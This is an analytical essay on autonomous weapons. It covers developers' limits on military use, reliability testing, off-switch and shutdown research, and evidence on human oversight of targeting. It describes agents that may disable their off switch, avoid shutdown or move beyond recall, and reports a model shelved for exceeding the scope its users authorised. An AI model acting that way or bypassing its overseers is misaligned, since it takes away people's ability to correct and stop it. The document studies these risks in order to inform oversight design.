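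Schieman also accepts that machines may overcome these difficulties, perhaps sooner than anyone expects. Language models can now discuss what counts as a reasonable precaution, so vague words are probably less of an obstacle than they were. But a model that explains the law well may still misapply it to a blurred image of a van.

### What AI developers told the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, disagreed publicly with the Pentagon about autonomous weapons. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic would not drop its limits on using them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

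In its own statement, Anthropic called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and said fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But it held that today's frontier AI systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". It said it had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

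Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also compared the models with soldiers. He wrote that without proper oversight the models could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that "our highly trained, professional troops exhibit every day". Heller would probably say that Amodei, too, idealises soldiers, and the Army's own survey suggests that not all troops consistently show such judgement. Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war, responded to Amodei by calling him a liar who wanted personal control of the American military.

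OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon had accepted limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) listed the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons among its red lines, but the contract allows "all lawful purposes", subject to safety protocols and other conditions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* explains that the company will provide its models only through the cloud and not on devices in the field, where someone might use them in autonomous lethal weapons. This restriction makes such use harder, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't consult a cloud model, but it doesn't show how well the model would judge a target while the drone was connected.

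Anthropic's warning deserves some weight, since companies seldom tell a large customer that their product isn't good enough. But it was a judgement that didn't include an error rate, and it concerned the general-purpose models of early 2026. A much simpler program that recognises one class of warship by its radar signature might be reliable enough to use in the open ocean, even if no language model could be trusted to choose targets in a town.

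## Whether a machine that judges better will stay predictable and obedient

A weapon could make fewer mistakes than any soldier and still be hard to command. Its commander might be unable to predict the mistakes it does make, or it might keep going when he tries to stop it. Either problem can occur without the other. A missile may surprise the officer who launched it but still destroy itself as soon as he sends the signal. A commander may correctly predict everything another weapon does, including that it will continue its attack after he orders it to stop.

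### Reliable on average

Engineers have traditionally judged machines and weapons by their reliability, as Wallach pointed out in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016). This works well for rifles, because those of the same model tend to jam for the same few reasons, which armourers know. Software that learns from examples is harder to judge this way because it may have learned the wrong pattern, as did a program that recognised wolves by the snow in the photos. Engineers call such software brittle because it can fail abruptly when the scene changes.

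Suppose a weapon has to find lorries that carry rocket launchers. It mistakes every tractor towing a hay trailer for a launcher but classifies 99% of all other vehicles correctly. If one vehicle in 1,000 is such a tractor, the weapon's overall accuracy is still 98.9%. A test on 1,000 vehicles picked at random would have about a 37% chance of including no such tractor. If it included one, testers would see one extra mistake among about ten others. During the harvest, when one vehicle in ten on the road is a tractor towing hay, the weapon's accuracy falls to about 89%, and the additional vehicles it mistakes for launchers are all farmers' tractors.

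UNIDIR's *Publications on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Military Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a guide from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, calls such failures "known unknowns". A military can be sure that some will happen but cannot anticipate what they will be.

### What testing can establish

Testing can set an upper bound on how often a weapon fails under test conditions. If it passes 1,000 independent trials without a mistake, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate under those conditions is below about 0.3%. To lower that bound to 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake. Even then, they would not have learned how the weapon responds to objects left out of the trials, such as hay trailers.

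In GCSP's *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), Missy Cummings, who proposed human certification, expects AI in weapons to have the same problems as self-driving cars. These include poor handling of uncertainty and latent failures, which stay hidden until particular circumstances bring them out. She considers generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, highly unsuitable for weapons, partly because it can introduce uncontrolled randomness. A weapon that used it might pass a test and then fail the same test when it is repeated.

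Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that no test can give a weapon a single reliability score. Even if reliability means only how rarely a rifle jams, it differs between a forest, a swamp and a sandy desert, and a sandstorm can change it within an hour. It also depends on the user, since a trained marine will regularly clear sand from the breech. Wood therefore proposes assessing a weapon's reliability for a particular task and user. He also proposes comparing soldiers using autonomous weapons with soldiers using ordinary ones, instead of comparing machines with soldiers.

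This argument is persuasive for rifles, because a marine can see the sand. But skill makes up only for weaknesses the user knows about. An experienced officer who has never heard of the problem with hay trailers is no safer than a novice, and may be less safe if he has come to trust the weapon after a long run of good results.

Wood also points out that armies rely on combat dogs and soldiers without being able to see inside their minds. So a weapon might be reliable even if nobody can explain its decisions. It is less clear whether that would satisfy the law. The first of ten questions in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) is whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Dogs and soldiers also differ from such a weapon because officers have long experience of how they fail. Officers expect a frightened recruit to shoot too early,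 but little in their experience would lead them to expect a weapon to have trouble with hay.

*AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* (Davidovic and Regan, 2023) recommends testing a weapon throughout its life, introducing it gradually and using it only within a clearly defined "operational envelope", the set of conditions it is meant for. For example, an envelope could rule out using a weapon in farmland if it had passed its tests in the desert. Gradual introduction would reveal some failures while only a few weapons were in use, though those failures might already have killed someone.

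Machines with better judgment would fail less often, but their failures might not be easier to foresee. Developers usually correct the mistakes they know about, so the remaining mistakes may mostly be ones nobody has thought of. Commanders would therefore have a strong reason to want weapons they can stop.

### The off-switch game

A robot that can achieve its objective only while it is running has a reason to keep running, even if nobody has programmed it to protect itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when such a robot would still let a person switch it off. In the game, a robot considering an action can go ahead without asking, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, a human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that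 is, while she knows how good the action would be.

If the human always chooses correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives. She allows the action only if it is good and switches the robot off only if it is bad, so either choice serves the robot's objective. This holds even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, though the benefit of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes surer. If it is completely certain, it gains nothing by waiting and may lose if she makes a mistake.

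The robot's reason to wait depends both on its uncertainty about what is best and on the human's decisions being good evidence of it. If the human pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no reason to allow it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also imagine an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the child's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

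They put these considerations into a formula for the case where the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here Δ is how much better waiting is than the robot's best alternative. π is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the action's value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it equally often but at random. The robot waits only if the first term is larger.

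### A simplified version for weapons

In this simplified version of the game, a permissible attack is worth +10, a wrongful attack is worth −10, and holding fire is worth 0. The machine estimates that the attack is permissible with probability p. It can attack at once or let a human decide, and the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether or not the attack is permissible.

- Attacking at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10.
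- Deferring to the human is worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e, or 10p − 10e.

Deferring is better than attacking only if e is below 1 − p. Since 1 − p is the chance that the machine would be wrong to attack, it gains only by deferring to someone less likely to be wrong than it is. (If p is below one half, the machine's best alternative is to hold fire, and deferring is better than that only if e is below p.)

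| Machine's estimate that the attack is permissible | Value of attacking at once | Value of deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time | Human error rate below which deferring is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |

If only accuracy matters, a machine has reason to defer to its commander only when the commander is more likely to be right. The same commander can be worth asking when the machine is 60% sure but not when it is 95% sure. If engineers built a weapon only to be as accurate as possible, it would leave fewer decisions to its commander as its judgement improved.

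The result changes if a wrongful strike is much worse than a missed target. If a wrongful strike is worth −100 instead of −10, a machine that is 95% sure does better to defer to anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time, because even a fairly careless officer would stop most of the rare wrongful strikes. Engineers can therefore make a weapon more likely to defer by giving wrongful strikes more weight.

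But this would also make the weapon less willing to attack when ordered. Suppose the machine is only 80% sure that the attack is permissible, even after taking the commander's order into account. With the original values, attacking is worth +6, so it would obey. If a wrongful strike is worth −100, attacking is worth −12, so it would refuse. The off-switch game is about whether a machine lets people stop it, which is only part of obedience.

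### Machines that are confidently wrong

The machine's confidence may also be mistaken. Suppose a weapon estimated a 90% chance that an attack was permissible when the true chance was 25%, which would make it as overconfident as the missile-finding program General Simpson described. Suppose also that its commander erred 20% of the time. With the original values, the weapon would calculate that attacking was worth 8 and deferring 7, so it would attack. In fact, attacking would be worth −5 on average and deferring +0.5.

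Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard for people to correct. Engineers can't solve this just by making the agent very uncertain about everything, because an underconfident agent is ineffective. In the paper's simulations, an agent that was more uncertain than the evidence justified did less good, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

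Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that was wrong about what the person giving it orders valued. Each action had several features that mattered to her, usually ten. When the robot's model of her values left out some of these features, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that followed every order.

For example, a weapon's model of its commander's aims might include military advantage and deaths from the blast, but not whether civilians will need a road afterwards. The commander orders the weapon to spare a bridge because families will have to cross it tomorrow. The model contains no reason for this order, so the software classifies it as a mistake. Better estimates of the blast would only increase the software's confidence that the order is wrong. Obeying the order would protect the families from an error the weapon cannot detect.

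Irrelevant extra features, by contrast, made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore think it is much safer to include too many features than too few.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proposes a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while its software checks whether any set of values in its model could make that order the best choice. If the software often finds none, the model is probably missing something and the robot should go on obeying. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, this check improved the results when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't. For a weapon, the check could catch only the gaps that its training exercises exposed, and ten orders on a training range would probably not include a case such as a bridge that refugees need.

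Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience. This is good advice if the machine's hidden errors are likely to do more harm than the commander's mistakes, but it would not save the patients in a clinic if the commander misread the map and ordered a strike on it. A weapon that always stopped when told to but could refuse to attack would avoid part of this problem, because it would spare a bridge when ordered to and could still refuse to strike the clinic.

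### What the models assume

The off-switch game, like the model of Milli and colleagues, assumes that the human and the machine share a goal. It also assumes that asking the human does no harm in itself. In the simplified version, a machine that is 80% sure gains only 1 point by asking an officer who is wrong 10% of the time, so any delay that loses more than 1 point removes the reason to ask. That could easily happen when a missile is ten seconds from a ship.

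*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human has all the information the machine has. It proves that if either the human or the machine has all the other's information, that side can make every decision without loss, provided the human is rational. So if a weapon has detected the clinic and has everything in the commander's briefing, it gains nothing by asking him.

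When each has information that the other lacks, the best arrangement can be surprising. In one of their examples, an assistant has some code for deleting files from a person's computer. She knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two the code was written for. Both systems and both kinds of code are equally likely, and these are the values of running the code:

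| Operating system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which system its code is for, so she should allow the code on the new system and forbid it on the old one. The average result is +1. The average rises to +1.75 if the assistant runs code for the old system without asking, since a mistake there does little harm, and asks only about code for the new one. The best policy therefore sometimes bypasses the human even when she is perfectly rational.

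Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less often. Letting them exchange a limited number of messages can have the same effect. Better information for the human never worsens the best achievable result, so a military has good reason to give commanders better video. But it shouldn't assume the weapon will then defer more often.

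Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers what happens when a person's answers can mislead because she lies, deceives herself or is misheard. In one example, a robot is 90% sure that Alice would like an expensive hotel. Booking it is worth 45 on average if she would and −5 if she would not. If her answer always reflects what she prefers, asking is worth 40.5 and booking without asking is worth 40. But if the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%, the robot does better to book without asking. The simplified weapons game gives a limit of 10% at the same level of confidence. The limit is much lower for the hotel because an unwanted booking loses only 5 on average, while a missed one forgoes 45.

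Neth also distinguishes listening from deferring. Under the standard assumptions about rational choice, a robot never does worse by hearing Alice's answer if it is free to ignore the answer. A weapon designed on this basis might ask its commander for permission, receive a refusal and attack anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed a related weakness in their model. If the robot could learn about its objective from other sources, it might disable the switch, consult those sources and decide for itself.

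The robot's uncertainty was supposed to spare engineers from describing people's preferences exactly. But Neth points out that once answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on the probabilities it starts with, which are presumably just as hard to get right. This objection is serious for anyone who wants a guarantee of deference, but less so for a military that wants a weapon to defer in most cases. Still, Neth warns that even one failure to defer could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, as killing someone is.

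Deference is even harder to secure without such uncertainty. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), an agent that treats its goal as settled, and human intervention as mere interference, has a reason to avoid being overruled. Three theorems in *The Shutdown Problem* show that agents meeting some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button. More patient agents will sacrifice more to do so, which would be troubling in a submarine designed to wait for weeks.

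### How far this applies to real weapons

These results are about agents that choose the action with the best expected outcome, or follow a similar rule. Neth acknowledges that nothing in current AI designs obviously corresponds to such rules. A program that only sorts radar returns into warships and other vessels doesn't compare the value of obeying with the value of disobeying, and becoming more accurate won't enable it to disconnect its off switch.

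Engineers decide in advance what a stop signal will do in a weapon like that. They can use the condition that e must be below 1 − p to judge when a commander's intervention is likely to make the result worse. They may still decide that the weapon should always obey the signal, because they distrust its confidence estimates or think a human must have the final say.

The danger is greater with a weapon that makes its own plans. If its commander gives it a goal and lets it work out the steps, those steps could include moving out of radio range before he can recall it. It could do this because the plan scored better without the interruption, even if it had no instinct for self-preservation.

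General-purpose AI models already make plans of this kind for civilian tasks, and they do not always stay within their instructions. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not reliably stay within the scope users had authorised, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model was more capable than OpenAI's earlier models but stayed within scope less reliably than its predecessor.

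One civilian case proves very little about weapons. The model pushed ahead without asking its users, rather than overruling them with better judgment. A targeting program with a single narrow task would have far fewer ways to exceed its orders. OpenAI also found the problem in its own tests and kept the model from the public, whereas a military losing a war might use a weapon despite a similar problem.

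## Whether a human overseer improves on a more accurate machine

An obvious safeguard against a weapon that might exceed its orders is a person who can overrule it, either by approving or rejecting each attack beforehand or by watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. But this overseer can also overrule the weapon when it is right. If the machine errs less often than he does, he improves the results only if he corrects more mistakes than he introduces.

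### When overruling a machine helps

In the invented example of 1,000 proposed strikes, the machine decides 945 correctly and 55 wrongly. An overseer who corrects 28 of the 55 mistakes improves the results only if he overturns fewer than 28 of the 945 correct decisions, or about 3%. If a better machine makes only 10 mistakes and he again corrects half of them, he must overturn fewer than 5 of its 990 correct decisions, or about 0.5%, to improve the results. It is therefore harder for him to improve on a more accurate machine, even if his own judgement is as good as before.

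If the commander in the example overruled the machine whenever he disagreed with it, the number of mistakes would rise from 55 to 65, because he is right in only 46 of the 102 cases where they disagree. To improve on the machine, he would have to know in which of those cases to overrule it.

These totals count a wrongful strike and a missed target equally. If wrongful strikes are much worse, an overseer can lower overall accuracy and still be worth having. Suppose the commander can only veto the machine's strikes, and he prevents 6 of its 10 wrongful strikes but also stops 40 permissible ones. His veto is worthwhile only if a wrongful strike is at least about seven times as bad as a missed target.

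### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together on the same task. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

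| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, where people alone were better than the AI | +0.46 |

People did better on average with AI help than without it, but people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better, letting it decide alone would have given more accurate results.

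Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without having tested it, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

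In over 95% of the systems reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an officer would when approving a weapon's proposed target. But few of the tasks resembled combat, and the results varied widely. *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, cited here as *Confirmation bias* (2025), notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

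More recent evidence again shows a loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 420 papers). In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have introduced errors, but the results match the pattern they found in 2024.

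### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

An overseer can fail by accepting a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias, or by rejecting good output because it comes from a machine, which they call algorithm aversion.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

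People who knew little about AI changed their answers after about 20% of the AI's recommendations. The figure was 25% among those with some background in AI and 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge may make people overconfident in AI. But some of the AI's advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where everyone could see enough to work out the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Those percentages are calculated over trials with both right and wrong advice. When the analysis was limited to trials with wrong advice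 and adjusted for factors such as age and practice scores, the cadets followed the advice about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing as when it was still in testing. The public made almost no distinction. Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment could not establish this because the cadets had volunteered and took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

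The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, and the public in 45%. These figures are hard to interpret because the number of trials looks too high. The paper says the AI contradicted the participant's first answer in all of them, and it counts 516 for the cadets. But the cadets should have received AI advice in only about 524 of the easier rounds (236 × 5 × 4/9), including rounds where the advice agreed with their first answer. If the 516 include rounds in which the advice agreed with a correct first answer, many of the apparent rejections were by cadets who had no reason to change anything.

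An Australian Army study found that AI output had little effect either way. In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to operate a simulated remote gun, and reported the results in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers. The trainees had orders to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

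Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the trainees' decisions. In one set of clips, the trainees were much more likely to decide wrongly when the stranger was carrying a camera than when he was carrying a rifle, and correct labels did not reliably prevent these errors. The researchers had warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong, which may have led them to rely on what they saw instead. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a small effect.

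An overseer who ignores a machine avoids its mistakes but gets no benefit from its accuracy. If he makes the final decision, the results will be the same as if he had worked alone.

### Approving targets quickly

Military software can produce targets faster than people can examine them. Kahn and colleagues describe how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to find targets. Twenty people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed over 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly took minutes to give senior commanders information that used to take hours or days.

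An officer who approved 80 targets in an hour would have 45 seconds for each. If the machine were wrong about 1% of them, he would see less than one wrong target an hour on average, and he would have to find it without rejecting many of the correct ones. In 45 seconds he could confirm that a warship was still where analysts had found it that morning, but he could hardly investigate who lived in a house.

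Giving officers more time to review targets would not help if they were willing to accept too much uncertainty. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to approve targets from the Lavender program were probably incorrect, and that its use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

Overseers may also check less carefully as machines improve. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more errors from over-relying on automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 500 correct targets in a row has good reason to trust the next one, but that trust makes him less likely to notice if it is wrong.

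### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews fired in eleven engagements. They intercepted ballistic missiles in nine of them, but in the other two they destroyed friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. Patriot classified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, according to a British accident summary quoted by The Register (2004). Patriot's crew had 60 seconds to decide what it was, according to a Times report listed by the AI Incident Database. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* lists several causes that a Royal Air Force inquiry identified, including Patriot's classification rules, its autonomous operation and the Tornado's failure to broadcast the signal identifying it as friendly.

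After that, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They kept Patriot in automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it, but put the launchers on standby so that it could not fire until a crew made them ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the system for decades, describes this arrangement.

Human review failed when radar interference created a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the crews to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare for an attack. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so that his order would trigger a launch. The first available launcher fired and destroyed the F/A-18.

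Hawley's earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), traced the problem to years before the war. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include this information. The training emphasised routine drills over judgement, the army often put inexperienced people in key positions, and the prevailing culture encouraged crews to trust the system without question.

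An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Either way, having the power to stop the missile did not ensure that the officer would recognise when to use it.

The shootdowns are strong evidence that an overseer can miss a machine's mistakes, but they don't show that Patriot would have done better without its crews. General distrust of the system would not have been enough, because the crews needed a way to tell the two false targets from the nine real ones. If they had blocked about half of the eleven engagements at random, they would on average have saved one aircraft and let four or five missiles through.

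In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Measuring the human share of the outcome

If a human always approves what the machine proposes, his approval makes no difference to who is attacked. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, developed a way to measure how much difference he makes. For a weapon that classifies targets and leaves the final decision to a person, the human share is:

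Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final action, to attack or not, and Y is the machine's classification. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(Z | Y) is how uncertain the final action remains to someone who knows the machine's classification. If the human always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains and his share is 0. His share is 100% if his decisions have no connection with the machine's classification.

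In a simple example of what happens as the machine improves, half of the objects are targets, and attacking a civilian object is as bad as missing a target. A human working alone is right 69% of the time. He then receives the machine's classification, knows how accurate it is, and combines it perfectly with his own independent evidence.

| Machine alone is right | Human with the machine's verdict is right | How often he should overrule it | Human share |
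|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 74% | 18% | 69% |
| 84% | 85% | 3% | 20% |
| 93% | 93% | 0.2% | 2% |

The machine in the second row is twice as sensitive as the human, so it separates targets from other objects twice as well by a standard statistical measure. The machine in the third row is three times as sensitive. Douer and Meyer found the same pattern with fewer targets and different costs. The human share fell below 20% once the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the human, and close to 0 once it was more than three times as sensitive.

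The human share falls even though this overseer is attentive and perfectly rational, because he has good reason to follow the better machine. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading, since it may leave someone accountable for outcomes he barely influences. In their model, the share is the same whether the overseer must approve an attack or can only stop it. But the model doesn't account for how much time he has, and the Patriot crews had very little.

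A larger human share can come with worse results. If the commander in the invented example overruled the machine whenever he disagreed, his share would be about 72%, but he would make ten more mistakes than the machine alone. A law requiring a minimum human share could therefore encourage militaries to buy worse machines, or encourage officers to disagree with good ones.

A human's contribution can also be very valuable even when his share is small, because the formula measures how often he changes the outcome, not how much is at stake when he does. An officer who overrules a machine twice in 1,000 cases might prevent the destruction of a full hospital, but his share would still be only about 2%.

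Douer and Meyer found an exception to the fall in the human's share. A rational human relies less on the machine if he and its designers put very different values on the possible outcomes. When the machine's sensitivity was three times the human's, his share could still be 40–50%, compared with less than 10% when he and the designers had similar values. An officer who thinks a machine's designers accepted too many civilian deaths may have a large influence even if the machine recognises targets much better than he does. Whether his influence improves the results depends on whether his values or the designers' are right.

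### What a less accurate human can add

An overseer can be useful even if he is less accurate than the machine. In the table, a human who is right 69% of the time slightly improves on a machine that is right 84% of the time by overruling it only when his own evidence is unusually strong. If they could pool all their evidence, instead of the machine giving only a verdict, they would be right about 87% of the time.

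To improve on a more accurate machine, a human overseer needs information that the machine lacks. A commander may have heard by telephone that refugees will cross a bridge in ten minutes, which no camera on the weapon could show. If he looks at the same blurred image as the machine, he may make the same mistake. A less accurate judge usually adds little by checking that image again, although a person may notice something odd that the software was not designed to detect.

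The benefit of people and AI making different errors is clearest in the bird experiment, where the two together did much better than either alone. But the people in that experiment were already more accurate than the AI. In the hotel-review experiment, people were less accurate than the AI, and they corrected some of its mistakes but added more of their own.

An overseer can also look for patterns across many attacks, even if he is worse than the machine at judging each one. If a weapon mistakes tractors towing hay for rocket launchers, an officer might not be able to recognise a tractor in a grainy image, but he could suspend every weapon of that type after three reports of dead farmers. That may prevent the same fault from killing many more people. Experiments that count correct answers to separate questions would not measure this contribution.

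### Whether relying on machines erodes moral skill

Some philosophers argue that people who leave moral decisions to machines will gradually lose the ability to make them. Dobos and colleagues trace this idea, known as moral deskilling, to Shannon Vallor. On this view, moral judgement is a skill that requires practice. A soldier has to notice what matters in a situation, weigh it and act on his conclusion. If he always relies on software to determine whom he may attack, he may be unable to make moral decisions himself when the software fails or its advice is bad, or later in civilian life.

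The argument is plausible because other skills fade without practice, but it concerns change over time, which the experiment by Dobos and colleagues did not test, since each trainee watched only 12 clips. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that their pooled results do not establish how working with AI affects how well people retain skills. A direct test would follow two similar groups of soldiers for a year or more, one making targeting decisions with software and the other without it, and then give both groups unfamiliar cases with no software.

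The Patriot crews are only indirect evidence. Hawley describes how their job gradually changed from operating the system to supervising it, while training and procedures failed to keep up. They relied on the machine too much and lacked the judgement to question it, though they may never have had that judgement, because their training had emphasised drills. Identifying aircraft and missiles, their main task, is also different from deciding how many civilian deaths a target is worth.

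Even if the claim is true, it doesn't follow that people should make the real decisions to stay in practice. In the invented example, letting the commander decide would cause 20 wrongful strikes instead of 10, which is a lot of harm to accept for the sake of practice. He could instead practise on simulated strikes and past cases, where his mistakes would kill nobody. Simulations can't fully reproduce the pressure of a real decision, so they may preserve the skill only partly.

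### Designs that might make an overseer useful

One proposal is to have the overseer record his own judgement before he sees the machine's, so that he has to think for himself. Both aircraft experiments did this with every participant, and some still followed wrong advice, so it does not eliminate automation bias. The experiments could not show whether it reduces the bias, because no participant saw the advice first.

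More time should also help, especially if the overseer can use it to learn something new. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unknown. The standby arrangement for Patriot shows that a pause is useless if the person who ends it does not understand what will happen next.

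The case for independent information has a firmer basis in theory, since the human share in Douer and Meyer's model depends on what the human contributes beyond the machine's output. It also has some support from research. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to verify outputs independently and engage with them critically. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. For a weapon, independent verification might mean a second drone with a different kind of sensor, or a list of protected sites that the targeting software had not used.

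Another approach is to divide the work so that the human does not repeat what the machine does better. The machine could identify vehicles while an officer judged whether destroying them justified the expected civilian harm. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that when humans and machines divided some of the work, they performed better relative to whichever was better alone. They caution that this part of the analysis was exploratory and could not establish cause and effect.

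Training might teach overseers when to doubt a machine. After the shootdowns, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving Patriot operators more control and training them on confusing scenarios that included surprises. Hawley also wanted crews with more expertise. These were sensible responses to what had gone wrong, but the recommendations are not evidence that the changes would work.

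A military could test such remedies by inserting known errors into the machine's output during exercises, then counting how many errors each overseer caught and how many correct outputs he rejected. The errors would have to be about as rare as in real use, because an officer who expects an error in every ten targets will check more carefully than one who has not seen an error for a month.
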